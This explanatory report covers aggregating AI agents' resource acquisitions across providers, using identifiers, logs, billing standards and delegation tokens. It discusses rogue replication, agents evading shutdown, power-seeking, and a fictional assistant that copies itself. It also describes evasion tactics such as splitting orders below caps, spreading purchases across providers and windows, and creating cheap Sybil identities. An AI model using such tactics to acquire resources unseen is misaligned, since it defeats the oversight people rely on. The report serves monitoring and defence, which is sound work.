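# Adding up what AI agents acquire across providers: identifiers, logs, customer checks and data sharing

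## Why totals across many agents matter, and who holds the records

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as calling tools, running code or buying services. An agent needs computing power, access to an AI model and often money to spend, and it may get these from several companies at once. Each company keeps some record of what it supplied but sees little of what the others did. A person, a firm or a runaway process that directs several hundred agents can therefore acquire a great deal in total while each company sees only a small amount.

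Adding up what many agents acquire is largely a matter of record-keeping. Somebody has to label the agents, store what they did, check who the customers are, match records between companies and, where the companies are in different countries, get permission to share them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a precedent from financial regulation. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers. The infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of agents on the open internet did not exist in August 2026, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government.

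### Agents and the companies around them

Today's general-purpose agents consist of a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for the next step.

Suppose a retailer wants 20,000 product descriptions in Portuguese and orders them from a translation firm that runs agents and serves them to customers. The retailer is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the translation firm is the *deployer*. The firm has no language model of its own, so it buys access from a *model API provider*, a company that runs a model and sells the use of it through a programming interface (API), usually charging by the amount of text. It also rents servers from a *compute provider*, in most cases a cloud company. If the agent looks up brand names in an outside database, the database's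 operator is a *tool provider*, and if the agent pays for the lookup, a bank or card network is the *payment provider*.

One company can fill several of these roles. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" more broadly, to include any company that serves a model that users build agents with. For record-keeping, it is better to distinguish a company that sells model access from the operator of the finished agent, because the company does not see everything the operator sees. Some agents have no deployer because users run them on hardware they own or rent.

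The retailer's job will probably be split among several agent instances. An *agent instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, memory and permissions. The translation firm might start forty instances, each with 500 descriptions to translate. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare instances to the running processes of a computer program. The number of instances need not match the number of machines, since a provider can process requests from several instances in one batch on the same chip. An instance may also start another, called a *sub-agent*, say to check the safety warnings on electrical goods.

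Sub-agents are already common in programming, where commercial coding agents hand parts of a task to parallel workers. Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare in other business functions as of mid-2026. Even so, the number of sub-agents can be large. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.5, a model whose developer advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents.

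### Why a limit on each instance misses the sum

Suppose a principal runs 200 instances, each of which rents four AI chips, and spreads them evenly over 40 compute providers. The principal then has 800 chips, but each provider has rented out only 20 of them, in five small orders, and no instance looks unusual.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated the same problem inside one company. Fifty purchasing agents each managed a product line and could place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit. The company would tolerate $250,000 of exposure per trading day, meaning money it could not recover if the purchases proved a mistake. On an ordinary day, the agents bought independently and stayed within that limit. When a supplier's price alert made it sensible for all of them to buy immediately, the per-agent controls approved every order, and the fleet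 exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the allowed exposure. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the limit, but 200 agents reached 9.7 times the limit and 1,000 agents reached 48 times.

Those ratios are close to simple multiplication. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler hold the company's limit fixed while the fleet grows, so twenty times as many agents produce twenty times the exposure. A real firm with a thousand agents would presumably set a higher limit. The difficulty is that exposure multiplies with the number of agents, and a control that checks one order at a time cannot detect this.

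The two researchers also tested deliberate evasion. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below the cap got the full amount past the per-agent controls. A shared ledger, which charges every order against one running balance before the order goes through, let $459,000 through, however finely the attacker split the transfer. A circuit breaker that halted the fleet once losses hit the limit held them to 1.03 times the limit when it had instant information, but with a delay of a twentieth of the simulated day, losses reached 2.2 times the limit. Adding up several companies' invoices would take even longer.

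The ledger's success does not carry over easily to many providers. The ledger runs in software that the company controls and all fifty agents use, and it assumes that every order is assigned to the right principal's account. Separate cloud and model companies share no such software, and they may record the same principal under different names.

Sub-agents weaken a per-instance limit further. Reid and colleagues describe the usual rule for delegation, which is that a new instance should get only a subset of its parent's permissions. This rule limits each new instance but not the total across the parent and its sub-agents. If a parent with a $100 spending limit starts ten sub-agents and each gets the same limit, together they can spend $1,100 without breaking the rule. In 2024, Chan and colleagues noted that methods were lacking even for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

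Counting agents after the fact is no easier. *How to Count AIs* opens with a fictional case in which a household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection, and a cluster of cheaper agents from another developer joins in. When federal investigators arrive three months later, the cheaper agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues use the story to distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes agents as lasting actors with coherent goals. Adding up what each principal's agents acquire requires only thin identity, though a process that its principal no longer controls may require thick identity as well.

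On some platforms, even basic information about who is behind an agent is scarce. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. That is nearly ninety agents for each person found, so a cap on what each agent could acquire would have let the average person acquire nearly ninety times the cap.

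### What a total would be for

The least contentious use of these totals is to help a company control its own agents. Reid and colleagues list caps on resources, number of instances and cumulative spending among the measures against rogue replication, their term for an agent copying itself, securing computing power and evading shutdown. These caps work while the company still controls its agents. Once copies rent servers for themselves, the company's records of them stop and only the server sellers' records continue.

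Outside monitors would want the sellers' records for that reason. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 practitioners about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. It proposes looking for three patterns, one of which is an AI system acquiring resources beyond what its operators authorised. It rates unexpected replication across infrastructure as a valuable sign that outsiders have little chance of spotting on their own, but a good chance of spotting if regulators give them access to company data. It also says that the cloud and API companies that hold the traces are not the organisations now monitoring for AI safety.

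A total could also help governments decide when to halt AI development or deployment. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of meetings between scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), draws red lines against AI systems copying themselves without explicit human approval and against power-seeking. Its signatories want governments to prevent the development and deployment of systems that cross these lines, partly by making access to global markets depend on compliance. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines the capacity governments would need for a coordinated halt, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses which metrics could trigger a pause in development.

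A halt of this kind needs a measurement. The IDAIS text forbids an AI system to "unduly increase its power and influence" but doesn't specify an amount. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for an international agreement on clear and verifiable lines, and the word "unduly" is not clear or verifiable. One possible measure is a running total of the computing power, model access and money that one group of agents has acquired, compared with what its task requires.

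The same records would help to carry out the halt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments shut down and delete every copy of a dangerous AI system and later restrict the size of new training runs. To find every copy, they would need to know which companies were hosting them. An itemised total would give them roughly that information, at least for copies on rented hardware.

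A large total cannot show dangerous intent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent might reasonably use more resources for a more valuable goal. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in AI models, flags an acquisition as power-seeking only when it exceeds the minimum resources and permissions needed for the assigned task. Its designers can set that minimum in advance because they wrote the tasks, but a cloud company that rents out forty servers usually doesn't know what the minimum would be.

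Most large totals will come from ordinary businesses. A price alert pushed Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's fleet over its company's limit, even though every agent acted sensibly. When a shared ledger kept the company within that limit, it admitted only 14% of the orders in the rush. A hard stop triggered by a total alone would mainly affect firms like this one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* instead sets out a graded scale of warnings, and the signs of level 4 include three or more indicators converging in a single case. A total is better used as one such indicator and as a reason to ask the principal what the fleet is for.

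### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues set out three kinds of measure that would produce the necessary records.

An *agent identifier* is a label on an agent's outputs, such as a line in the header of a server request or a watermark on an image. Its designer has to decide which outputs carry it (perhaps only purchases, or requests for computing power above a certain amount), who may read it, and whether it identifies a particular instance or only shows that an AI agent is involved. A label that only shows an agent is involved is nearly useless for adding up what agents acquire, because it gives no way to tell which acquisitions belong together. An identifier can also link to an *agent card* with further details, such as who the user is and whether another agent started this one.

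*Real-time monitoring* checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that somebody can block or pause it. It suits clear rules, such as usage caps, and need not store anything. Chan and colleagues suggest flagging agents that exert significant influence on their surroundings, such as those that make economic transactions above a certain amount, use substantial computing power, have many sub-agents, or connect to many physical systems at once. Their concern is that an influential agent does more damage when it fails, not that the activity is harmful in itself. The deployer could pause the activity until it has confirmed that the user approved it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

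*Activity logs* are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs, from a brief summary to a complete transcript. Chan and colleagues want them mainly to work out afterwards what went wrong. They matter more for totals than the other two measures do, because quantities can't be added up unless they were recorded. Logs of different agents may also need to be combined, because a user can end one agent and start another with the same memory and purpose.

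Visibility measures start with the deployer, which already sees its agents' inputs and outputs. But a flag for "many sub-agents" will trip if one deployer hosts five hundred of them, and not if a hundred deployers host five each. Chan and colleagues recognised that a user could combine systems from different deployers into one agent, with no single part significant enough to justify visibility measures, and that a malicious user could do so on purpose. They suggest that compute providers could watch for large deployments and ask the customer for proof that visibility measures are in place, and that tool providers could turn away agents without identifiers.

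Those companies also have only partial views. A tool provider knows only about activity on its own service, and the operator of an ordinary website may mistake an agent for a person if it uses the site as a person would. Payment companies have begun to identify purchases made by agents. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each tell that an agent made the purchase, according to Reid and colleagues.

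| Company | What it can see | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Everything its own agents receive and produce, including requests to tools, though it may choose not to store it | The same principal's agents at other deployers; sub-agents that run elsewhere |
| Model API provider | The data that customers send to its model, the model's replies, the volume of use and the paying account | What the customer's software does with the replies; use of rival models |
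| Compute provider | The hardware a customer rents, for how long and at what price | Usually, whether the workload consists of agents and what task they have; hardware at other clouds or on private premises |
| Payment provider | Payer, payee, amount and time; under some schemes, that an agent made the purchase | The task behind the purchase; resources that cost nothing or that the customer paid for in advance |
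| Tool provider | Requests to its own service and the answers it returned | The rest of the agent's activity; in some cases, whether the user is an agent or a person |

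## What is counted, and how to avoid counting it twice

The companies in the table above keep overlapping records. When an agent buys access to a model, the seller records the sale, the payment provider records the payment, and the cloud company whose servers run the model may also record the usage. Adding up all these records would overstate what the agents acquired, so the total needs a definition before anyone collects data.

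### The total

A *linked group* is the set of agents, accounts and companies whose acquisitions an analyst adds up as one. Assume for now that the analyst knows who belongs to the group. For a group *G*, a type of resource *r* and a time window *W*, the total is

T(G, r, W) = Σₚ (Aₚ − Rₚ − Iₚ)

where the sum covers every supplier *p*. Aₚ is the amount that members of the group obtained from that supplier during the window. Rₚ is the amount that left the group again because a member returned it, got a refund or passed it to an outsider. Iₚ is the amount that members obtained from one another, and it differs from zero only when the supplier is itself in the group.

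Suppose an agent rents 100 GPU-hours from a cloud company (one GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for an hour). It cancels 20 of them for a refund and sells 30 to another agent in its group. The group's acquisitions add up to 130, with 100 for the first agent and 30 for the second. Subtracting the 20 released and the 30 transferred leaves 80, which is what the group has. The sale must not also be counted as a release, because that would subtract the 30 twice and give a total of 50.

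Releases are often the hardest part to observe. If a member rents 100 chips and sublets 60 of them to an outsider, the cloud company's records still show 100. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that cloud companies should, where relevant, ask who is subletting the computing power they rent out.

### Stocks and flows

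A *stock* is an amount held at one moment, such as rented chips, an account balance or the number of live credentials (keys and passwords that still work). A *flow* is an amount over a period, such as GPU-hours, spending or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). Renting 800 chips for one hour and renting one chip for 800 hours both come to 800 GPU-hours, but the largest stock is 800 chips in the first case and one in the second.

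The same distinction exists for computing power. Engineers measure a chip's performance in operations per second (FLOP/s) and the work it does in operations (FLOP). Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. Egan and Heim point out that this lets the companies convert a bill into FLOP without looking at the customer's data. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second performs at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, and real workloads fall short of that maximum.

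A limit on chips held at one time, such as the US threshold of 12 million TPP (about 750 Nvidia H100 chips), applies to a stock. The formula gives only the change in a stock over the window, so the analyst has to add the amount held at the start. Otherwise, a count that begins in June will miss servers that the group rented in May and still has. The analyst should also recalculate the stock after every record and keep the highest value, because a group that rents 800 H100s on Monday and returns them on Friday has a weekly total of zero even though it exceeded the US threshold.

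A group can also hold much more than it uses. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of how coding agents use computer resources, found that demand alternates between quiet periods and bursts of one or two seconds, with peaks of 15.4 times the average. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the isolated environments in which agents run their tools, and found the processors idle more than 80% of the time and the memory idle more than 50%. A total of acquisitions should include this idle capacity, because the group can still use it at any time.

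### Why one number will not do

Converting everything into dollars is difficult because the same resource has several prices. The FinOps Foundation's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2025), or FOCUS, a standard format for cloud and software bills, has separate columns for the cost at list price, the cost at the customer's negotiated price, the amount billed and the cost after spreading out prepayments. A customer may pay nothing for computing power it gets through free credits.

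Spending can rise while the amount of computing power rented falls. Park and colleagues used Amazon's price list to calculate what their agents' recorded activity would have cost if the operator had shut down the tool environment after every call. The charge for processors and memory would have fallen by 65%, but fees for repeatedly saving and restoring the environment would have raised the total bill to 4.9 times its previous level. A total in dollars would therefore show a large increase in acquisitions even though the agents had rented less computing power.

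Tokens are no better as a common unit. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of agents on physics research, warns that providers differ in how they split text into tokens and how they count output tokens. Totals also depend on how repeated text is counted. An agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at each step. If each of ten steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 55,000 tokens in all, although only 10,000 of them are new. The ledger in *The Organization of Inference* (2026) counts repeated history only once, so it would record 10,000. A provider that metered everything its model processed would record 55,000. Both methods are defensible, but an analyst can't add totals produced by different methods.

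Access rights have no natural measure of size. A key that opens a payroll system may have cost nothing, and ten read-only keys may matter less than one that allows changes. Any conversion rate between keys, dollars and GPU-hours is a judgement about what is dangerous, and whoever sets that rate influences which groups look large.

In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's shared ledger, a charge can be a single number when everything is money, or a list of numbers (a vector) when the losses have no common unit, though they did not test vectors. When they made the ledger charge half the true amount for each order, the fleet exceeded its limit in 32% of runs, and the ledger's balance did not show this.

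Separate totals also have a weakness, because a group can stay just below the limit on each one. An analyst can partly correct for this by checking whether several totals are close to their limits at once, which doesn't require converting them to a common unit.

### Four hundred agents and three ledgers

Suppose an operator runs 400 agents. Three hundred of them each spend $150 at cloud company A, and 250 each spend $40 at model API provider B, so 150 agents use both. All the purchases go through one payment provider.

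| Ledger | Agents | Spending per agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 300 | $150 | $45,000 |
| Model API provider B | 250 | $40 | $10,000 |
| Payment provider | 400 | $40, $150 or $190 | $55,000 |
| All three added together | 950 | n/a | $110,000 |

The operator has spent $55,000. Adding the three ledgers doubles that figure, because the payment provider's ledger contains every sale that A and B recorded. Adding the agent counts at A and B gives 550 instead of 400, because 150 agents appear twice. No agent spends more than $190, so a flag set at $1,000 per agent never fires, even though the fleet has spent 55 times that much.

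Correcting the two errors requires different information. To correct the dollar total, the analyst only needs to know that all these accounts belong to one operator, not which agent made each purchase. To correct the number of agents, the analyst has to recognise when the same agent appears at both A and B. Without a shared identifier, the analyst can tell from A's and B's ledgers only that the operator has between 300 and 550 agents.

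Accountants who combine cloud bills already have a rule for the dollar total. Alpay and Cowsert (2026) write in *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* that, before the latest version of FOCUS, adding costs across providers could count some of them twice or miss them, depending on who reported which row. Under the new rule, when someone merges billing datasets, a charge from a company that did not originate the cost and usage data has an effective cost of zero. In the example, the rule sets the payment provider's $55,000 to zero and keeps the $55,000 from A and B.

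The payment records are still worth keeping, because if B refused to report, they would be the only evidence of $10,000 in spending. A better procedure is to match payments to sales and count a payment only if it has no matching sale. This is harder when B sends one monthly invoice, because 250 agents' purchases then appear as a single payment of $10,000. FOCUS 1.4 adds invoice data that lets customers trace their usage to the bills they paid, and an analyst would need the same link.

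### When one provider rents from another

Now suppose B has no servers of its own and pays A $6,000 for the ones that handled these agents' requests. The operator has still spent $55,000, because B paid the $6,000 out of what the operator had paid it. An analyst who added B's payment to the operator's spending would count the $6,000 twice and get $61,000.

Computing power is harder to count. B's token counts and the chip-hours that A rented to B describe the same work, so a compute total can use one or the other but not both. B may handle many customers' requests on the same chip, so A cannot tell which chip-hours served this operator, and B would have to divide them up. FOCUS helps locate the overlap. It has separate columns for the companies that sell a service, host it and issue the invoice, so a bill from B would name A as the host.

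The answer changes if the operator secretly owns B and B has no other customers. B is then part of the linked group. Its $6,000 payment to A counts as the group's spending, and the $10,000 that the agents paid B is a transfer within the group. The formula gives $45,000 + $10,000 + $6,000 − $10,000 = $51,000.

Prepayment can double a total even within a single provider's records. Suppose a customer pays $12,000 in January for a year of capacity and uses $1,000 of it each month. Counting both the purchase and the usage gives $24,000. Microsoft distinguishes billed cost, the amount on the invoice, from effective cost, which spreads the purchase over the usage it covers. Both come to $12,000 over the year, but for June alone the billed cost is zero and the effective cost is $1,000. The purchase date is better for finding out when a group gained a claim on resources, and the usage date is better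 for finding out when it ran something.

### Failed and repeated operations

Agents often attempt the same operation more than once. Park and colleagues note that a run may contain overlapping, failed or retried operations in separate parts of the system. To tell these operations apart, their software attaches a shared identifier to each run and event and passes it from the model to the tools.

Whether a failed attempt should count depends on the resource. If an agent asks for a server five times and the cloud company has none free until the fifth, the agent has acquired one server. But a model call that ends in an error may already have used thousands of tokens, and those belong in the total. Counts of activity include both kinds of failure. *FrontierPhysics*, for example, counts failed and interrupted tool calls as steps.

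A timeout is the difficult case because the agent gets no reply, assumes that the order failed and sends it again. The cloud company may have started two servers, or it may have recognised the repeat and started one. Only the company's confirmation shows which happened. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design separates reserving an amount from confirming it, and requires that confirming the same order a second time have no further effect. A cross-provider total should likewise count confirmed supply, not requests.

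Permitted amounts are also a poor substitute for actual ones. If each of the 400 agents had a limit of $1,000, the limits would total $400,000 whatever the agents actually spent. Usage can also exceed a limit. In *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026), a comparison of AI research systems, the software checked some limits only after a call had finished, so the last call could exceed them. The researchers included the excess in their usage totals.

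Unlike double counting, missing records may make a total too low. *FrontierPhysics* leaves unavailable figures out of its averages instead of treating them as zero. This is sensible for an average, but leaving a figure out of a sum is the same as treating it as zero.

### The minimum record

An analyst needs certain fields in the records to calculate each term in the formula and to avoid the errors above. Seven fields are enough to calculate the total. The first is a *linking key*, a value that appears in several providers' records and lets an analyst match them.

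| Field | What goes wrong without it | Nearest equivalent in FOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| Linking key | Nobody can assign the record to a group | Billing account ID, which each provider issues for itself |
| Resource | Chips, tokens and money run together | Service category and product code |
| Quantity | The analyst can count transactions but not amounts | Consumed quantity |
| Unit | GPU-hours and GPU-minutes get added as equals | Consumed unit |
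| Time | The record fits no window, and the length of a rental is unknown | Start and end of the charge period |
| Counterparty | Transfers within the group look like new acquisitions | Service provider, host provider and invoice issuer |
| Direction | Returns and refunds increase the total | Charge category, with a marker for corrections |

An eighth field, a transaction reference, is useful in practice. Without one, an analyst can't tell two identical purchases from one purchase recorded twice, or match a payment to a sale.

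Ordinary bills already contain most of this information, but not the linking key, because FOCUS serves customers who read their own bills and already know which accounts are theirs. Even its resource identifiers need only be unique within one provider. Token accounting is also unfinished. Alpay and Cowsert leave it to FOCUS version 1.5, which TechTarget reported was still being defined and due in December 2026.

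### Choosing a window and a threshold

US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and Egan and Heim describe how customers responded by splitting their money across accounts and days. Linking the accounts deals with splitting across accounts. Detecting splitting across days requires a longer counting window, but a one-year window would be slow to reveal a fleet of agents that buys everything in an afternoon.

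Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend short windows for bursts and long ones for slow campaigns. In one of their simulations, an attacker spread a campaign over three windows, and a budget that reset in each window let 72% of it through. A single larger budget for the whole period either shut the fleet down or made no difference. For monitoring, which blocks nothing, it is fairly easy to calculate totals over several windows at once, such as a day, a month and a year.

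The windows should also roll forward instead of following the calendar. An operator that spends $27,500 on 31 January and the same on 1 February stays below a $50,000 limit in both months, but a rolling 30-day window shows $55,000 on the second day. Recent totals will still be provisional, because bills arrive late and providers correct them. Since version 1.3, FOCUS has let providers indicate how recent and complete their data are (FinOps Foundation, *Introducing FOCUS 1.3*, 2025). A total should include the same information.

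Where to set the threshold is a policy choice, but errors in the total can determine whether it works. If someone added all three ledgers, a $100,000 threshold would wrongly flag the operator of the 400 agents. Egan and Heim proposed a threshold close to the computing power used to train the largest models of 2023, with regular reviews and identity checks before a customer reached it. Their proposal dealt with training new models and did not cover running existing ones. A fleet of agents could acquire a great deal of money and access without using nearly that much computing power.

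They also suggest looking for purchases that exceed the expected scope of the customer's stated project, which suits agents better. A translation firm with 400 agents and a large contract would then attract less attention than a household assistant with 40. But customers who want to avoid attention can overstate the size of their project.

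## What agent identifiers name and how they are verified

Ordinary bills lack a key for linking records across providers. An agent identifier could serve as one if the agent presented the same identifier to every provider. The analyst would also have to know what the identifier names and whether the agent presenting it had the right to use it.

### Five things an identifier can name

In the earlier example of the retailer and its translation firm, the sub-agent that checks safety warnings might rent a server. The order could include the name of the language model, the firm's translation service (the *deployment*), the sub-agent, or the retailer. It could also include the *delegation chain*, the sequence through which permission to act passed from principal to agent to sub-agent.

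| What the identifier names | Adding up by it gives | For tracing one order, it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Purchases by everyone who uses that model | Which model to examine |
| Deployment | Purchases for all of the translation firm's customers | Which firm to contact |
| Instance | Purchases by one running copy, often very small | Exactly which copy acted |
| Delegation chain | The retailer's total, if every link is present and true | How permission reached the copy |
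| Principal | The retailer's total | Who is behind the order, but not which copy placed it |

Adding up what a principal's agents acquire requires an identifier that can be traced to that principal. A deployment's identifier is enough when the deployer works for itself, like the operator of the 400 agents in the earlier example. If the deployer serves many customers, the total under that identifier combines their purchases.

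*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) assigns identifiers to instances. It defines an instance by the user who started it and the text in the model's context, which makes it roughly one chat session, although regenerating a response creates a new instance. The paper works at this level because instructions, a malfunction or an attacker can make two copies of the same system behave differently, and an investigator needs to tell them apart. Instance identifiers help with tracing but not with adding up what a user acquires across sessions, because a user who opens fifty sessions has fifty identifiers, and the identifiers alone do not connect those sessions.

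In Chan and colleagues' proposal, an ID is a container that holds an identifier and a set of attributes, which may include test results, earlier incidents, the instances that created the current one, and the user's identity. Adding up what agents acquire requires the last two. But they think it may be appropriate to attach the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as a company's use of AI to operate critical infrastructure, and to reveal it only to government authorities. Under those limits, a cloud company could not add up purchases by user, but an authority with access to several companies' records could.

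Existing credentials are not enough to identify an AI agent across services. The token that a program presents to a service identifies a user or a device only at that service. An AI system's name in a request doesn't prove that the system sent it, because anyone can copy the name.

How long an identifier lasts matters as much as what it names. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) proposes short-lived identities tied to evidence such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. The service would check both at every critical operation, so that the operator could isolate an altered agent. This is good for security but makes it harder to add up what an agent acquires. If an agent gets a new identity for each task, its acquisitions are split across many small totals, unless each identity also refers to something that lasts.

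### One request, step by step

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, takes the opposite approach and gives each agent a permanent identifier. Much like the system for internet domain names, the proposal has one organisation keeping a worldwide register, while competing companies called registrars would enrol agents and issue their credentials. The proposal uses OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service without a password, and HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing individual web requests.

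Both rely on pairs of keys. The agent signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Suppose cloud company A accepts these credentials and the translation firm's agent wants to rent a server from it.

1. **Enrolment.** The firm's computer has a security chip, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), that can use private keys without releasing them. A registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip and sends a challenge that only this chip can answer. The register then assigns an identifier made of twenty random consonants, such as id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg, which Drake reserves for examples.
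2. **Issue of a token.** The agent asks the registrar for an OAuth token. The registrar sends a new challenge, the agent signs it, and the registrar returns a token that contains the agent's identifier, the intended recipient (cloud A), an expiry time and the agent's public key. Drake suggests a lifetime of about five minutes.
3. **Signing and presentation.** The agent writes its order and signs it together with the token, the full web address and a digest of the content. The signature also covers the time and a random number that the agent uses only once.
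4. **Verification.** Cloud A looks up which registrar may currently vouch for this identifier and rejects tokens from any other. It checks the registrar's signature, the recipient and the expiry time. It then uses the public key in the token to check the agent's signature, and refuses the order if the signature is more than about a minute old or the random number has appeared before.
5. **Recording.** Cloud A stores the identifier with the order. An agent may also have a readable nickname, but Drake requires long-lived records to use the permanent identifier, because nicknames can lapse.

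Chan and colleagues distinguish between tampering with an ID in transit, inventing an ID in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. An encrypted connection prevents tampering, and the registrar's signature exposes invented IDs. The agent's own signature guards against misuse of a genuine ID, because a thief who copies the ID still lacks the private key. This kind of misuse would distort totals the most, since the thief's purchases would be added to the victim's total instead of the thief's.

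Signatures can't protect against malicious software on the agent's own computer. Drake acknowledges that such software may be able to request signatures from the chip and so act as the agent. A valid signature proves that someone could use the key, but not what software was running or what its operator intended.

*Revocation* means withdrawing a credential before it would otherwise expire. In Drake's system, the agent's side can disable a key, but a token issued just before that still works until it expires, at most five minutes later if the registrar follows Drake's suggestion. For important orders, cloud A can avoid accepting such a token by asking the registrar whether it is still valid. Nobody, including the organisation that runs the register, may erase, reassign or switch off the identifier itself. If a court forced a registrar out of the system, every agent enrolled there would lose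 its credentials until it moved to another registrar, so the court could not target a single agent this way.

That rule makes sense for adding up purchases, because past purchases stay attached to the same name. It is less helpful to a government that wants to halt a particular fleet, because the government would have to ask each provider to refuse the fleet's identifiers.

Large companies already have a similar system for their own software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Back to the Future* (2026), recommends OAuth and SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, as a starting point for agents. SPIFFE gives each running program, or *workload*, a short-lived certificate after checking what the program is and which machine it is running on. The certificate contains a name that begins with the issuing organisation's domain and usually describes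 a kind of program, so forty copies of the translation agent might share one name. An outside provider can verify the name only if it has arranged to trust the issuing organisation's keys. SPIFFE names therefore work much like deployment identifiers. They can be used to group one company's purchases at several clouds, but not to link two companies with the same secret owner, because those companies would have unrelated names.

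### How a sub-agent can carry its parent's name

Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an instance to run an influence campaign. The instance creates many descendants, each of which tries to influence one person. If every descendant's ID links to the ID of the original instance, an investigator who catches one of them can find the rest.

OAuth's token exchange standard provides a way to do this. A parent agent trades its token for a new one that names the principal as the subject and the sub-agent as the current actor, with the parent nested inside as an earlier actor. Each further exchange adds another layer. A service that receives the token is supposed to base its decision on the subject and the current actor, and to treat the earlier actors as information only. This is enough to add up what a principal's agents acquire, because every token still names the principal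 as the subject.

In Drake's tokens, by contrast, the subject is the agent. The permanent record has no field for a parent, and he leaves relationships with operators to separate credentials that others may issue. Two sub-agents of the same parent would look unrelated to a cloud company that saw only their tokens. An analyst who adds up purchases by subject would therefore get a single agent's total from Drake's tokens and the principal's total from the other kind.

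Chains also create a new way to double count purchases. Suppose a parent agent spends $150 and its two sub-agents spend $40 each, so the principal has spent $230. If the analyst credits each purchase to every agent in its chain, the parent's subtotal is $230 and each sub-agent's is $40, which add up to $310. The analyst should count each purchase once, under the name at the top of the chain.

The issuer of a sub-agent's credential has to require the parent's token, because a sub-agent that reported its own parent could leave it out. This works when the parent and sub-agent use the same issuer. It fails when the parent opens a new account at another deployer and starts the sub-agent there, because the second deployer sees only a new customer. NIST mentions an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, that aims to pass the details of a permission along a series of calls and narrow it at each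 step. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, notes that NIST still considers it an open question how to handle the case where agent A starts agent B and B calls agent C.

### Shared logins and shared keys

Many agents have no identifier of their own. People give an agent their password, or let it run under their account on their own computer. NIST says this has quickly become common, and that outside businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from its user. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that a log may show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee did it, an agent did it on request, or an agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

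Agents sharing a person's login is less of a problem for calculating a total than for an investigation. If forty agents use one person's login at cloud A, cloud A's records already group their purchases under that person. But the analyst can't tell how many agents there were or separate their purchases from the person's own. A person who spends $5,000 a month looks the same as one who spends $200 and has agents that spend $4,800.

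Shared API keys cause more trouble. An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request. NIST points out that it does not prove identity, because any person or program that has the string can use it. Developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and if somebody steals one, the thief's usage counts toward the owner's total. A key can also cover too many people. When the translation firm sends all its customers' work to a model API provider under one key, the provider can correctly total the firm's usage but can't tell how much of it belongs to the retailer.

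NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Without that tie, one person's forty agents would appear unrelated if each had a separate identifier, whereas a shared login would at least group them together.

### Software identities cost almost nothing

A program can generate a key pair in well under a second. If an identifier requires nothing more, an operator can create as many as it likes and split its purchases among them. Security researchers call one party posing as many a *Sybil attack*. Every check in the step-by-step example would still succeed, because each identity is genuine.

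Drake's answer is to make identities depend on physical objects. He sorts them into five tiers by what holds the private key.

| Tier | What holds the key | What limits the number of identities |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A TPM in a physical computer | One identity per accepted chip |
| Portable | A smart card or security token | One identity per accepted device |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | No firm limit, because one device may create many keys |
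| Virtual | A protected key or virtual TPM supplied by a cloud company | Whatever the cloud company imposes |
| Declared | Ordinary software | Only the registrar's limits on enrolment |

In the sovereign and portable tiers, each chip or token can only ever support one identity. The register stores a fingerprint of the hardware and rejects a second enrolment, even after the first identity has closed. A TPM may hold several certified keys, so a registrar that accepted any of them could issue several identities for one chip. Drake therefore accepts only one kind of key, which the chip derives from a built-in seed, and requires the registrar to have the chip derive it again during enrolment.

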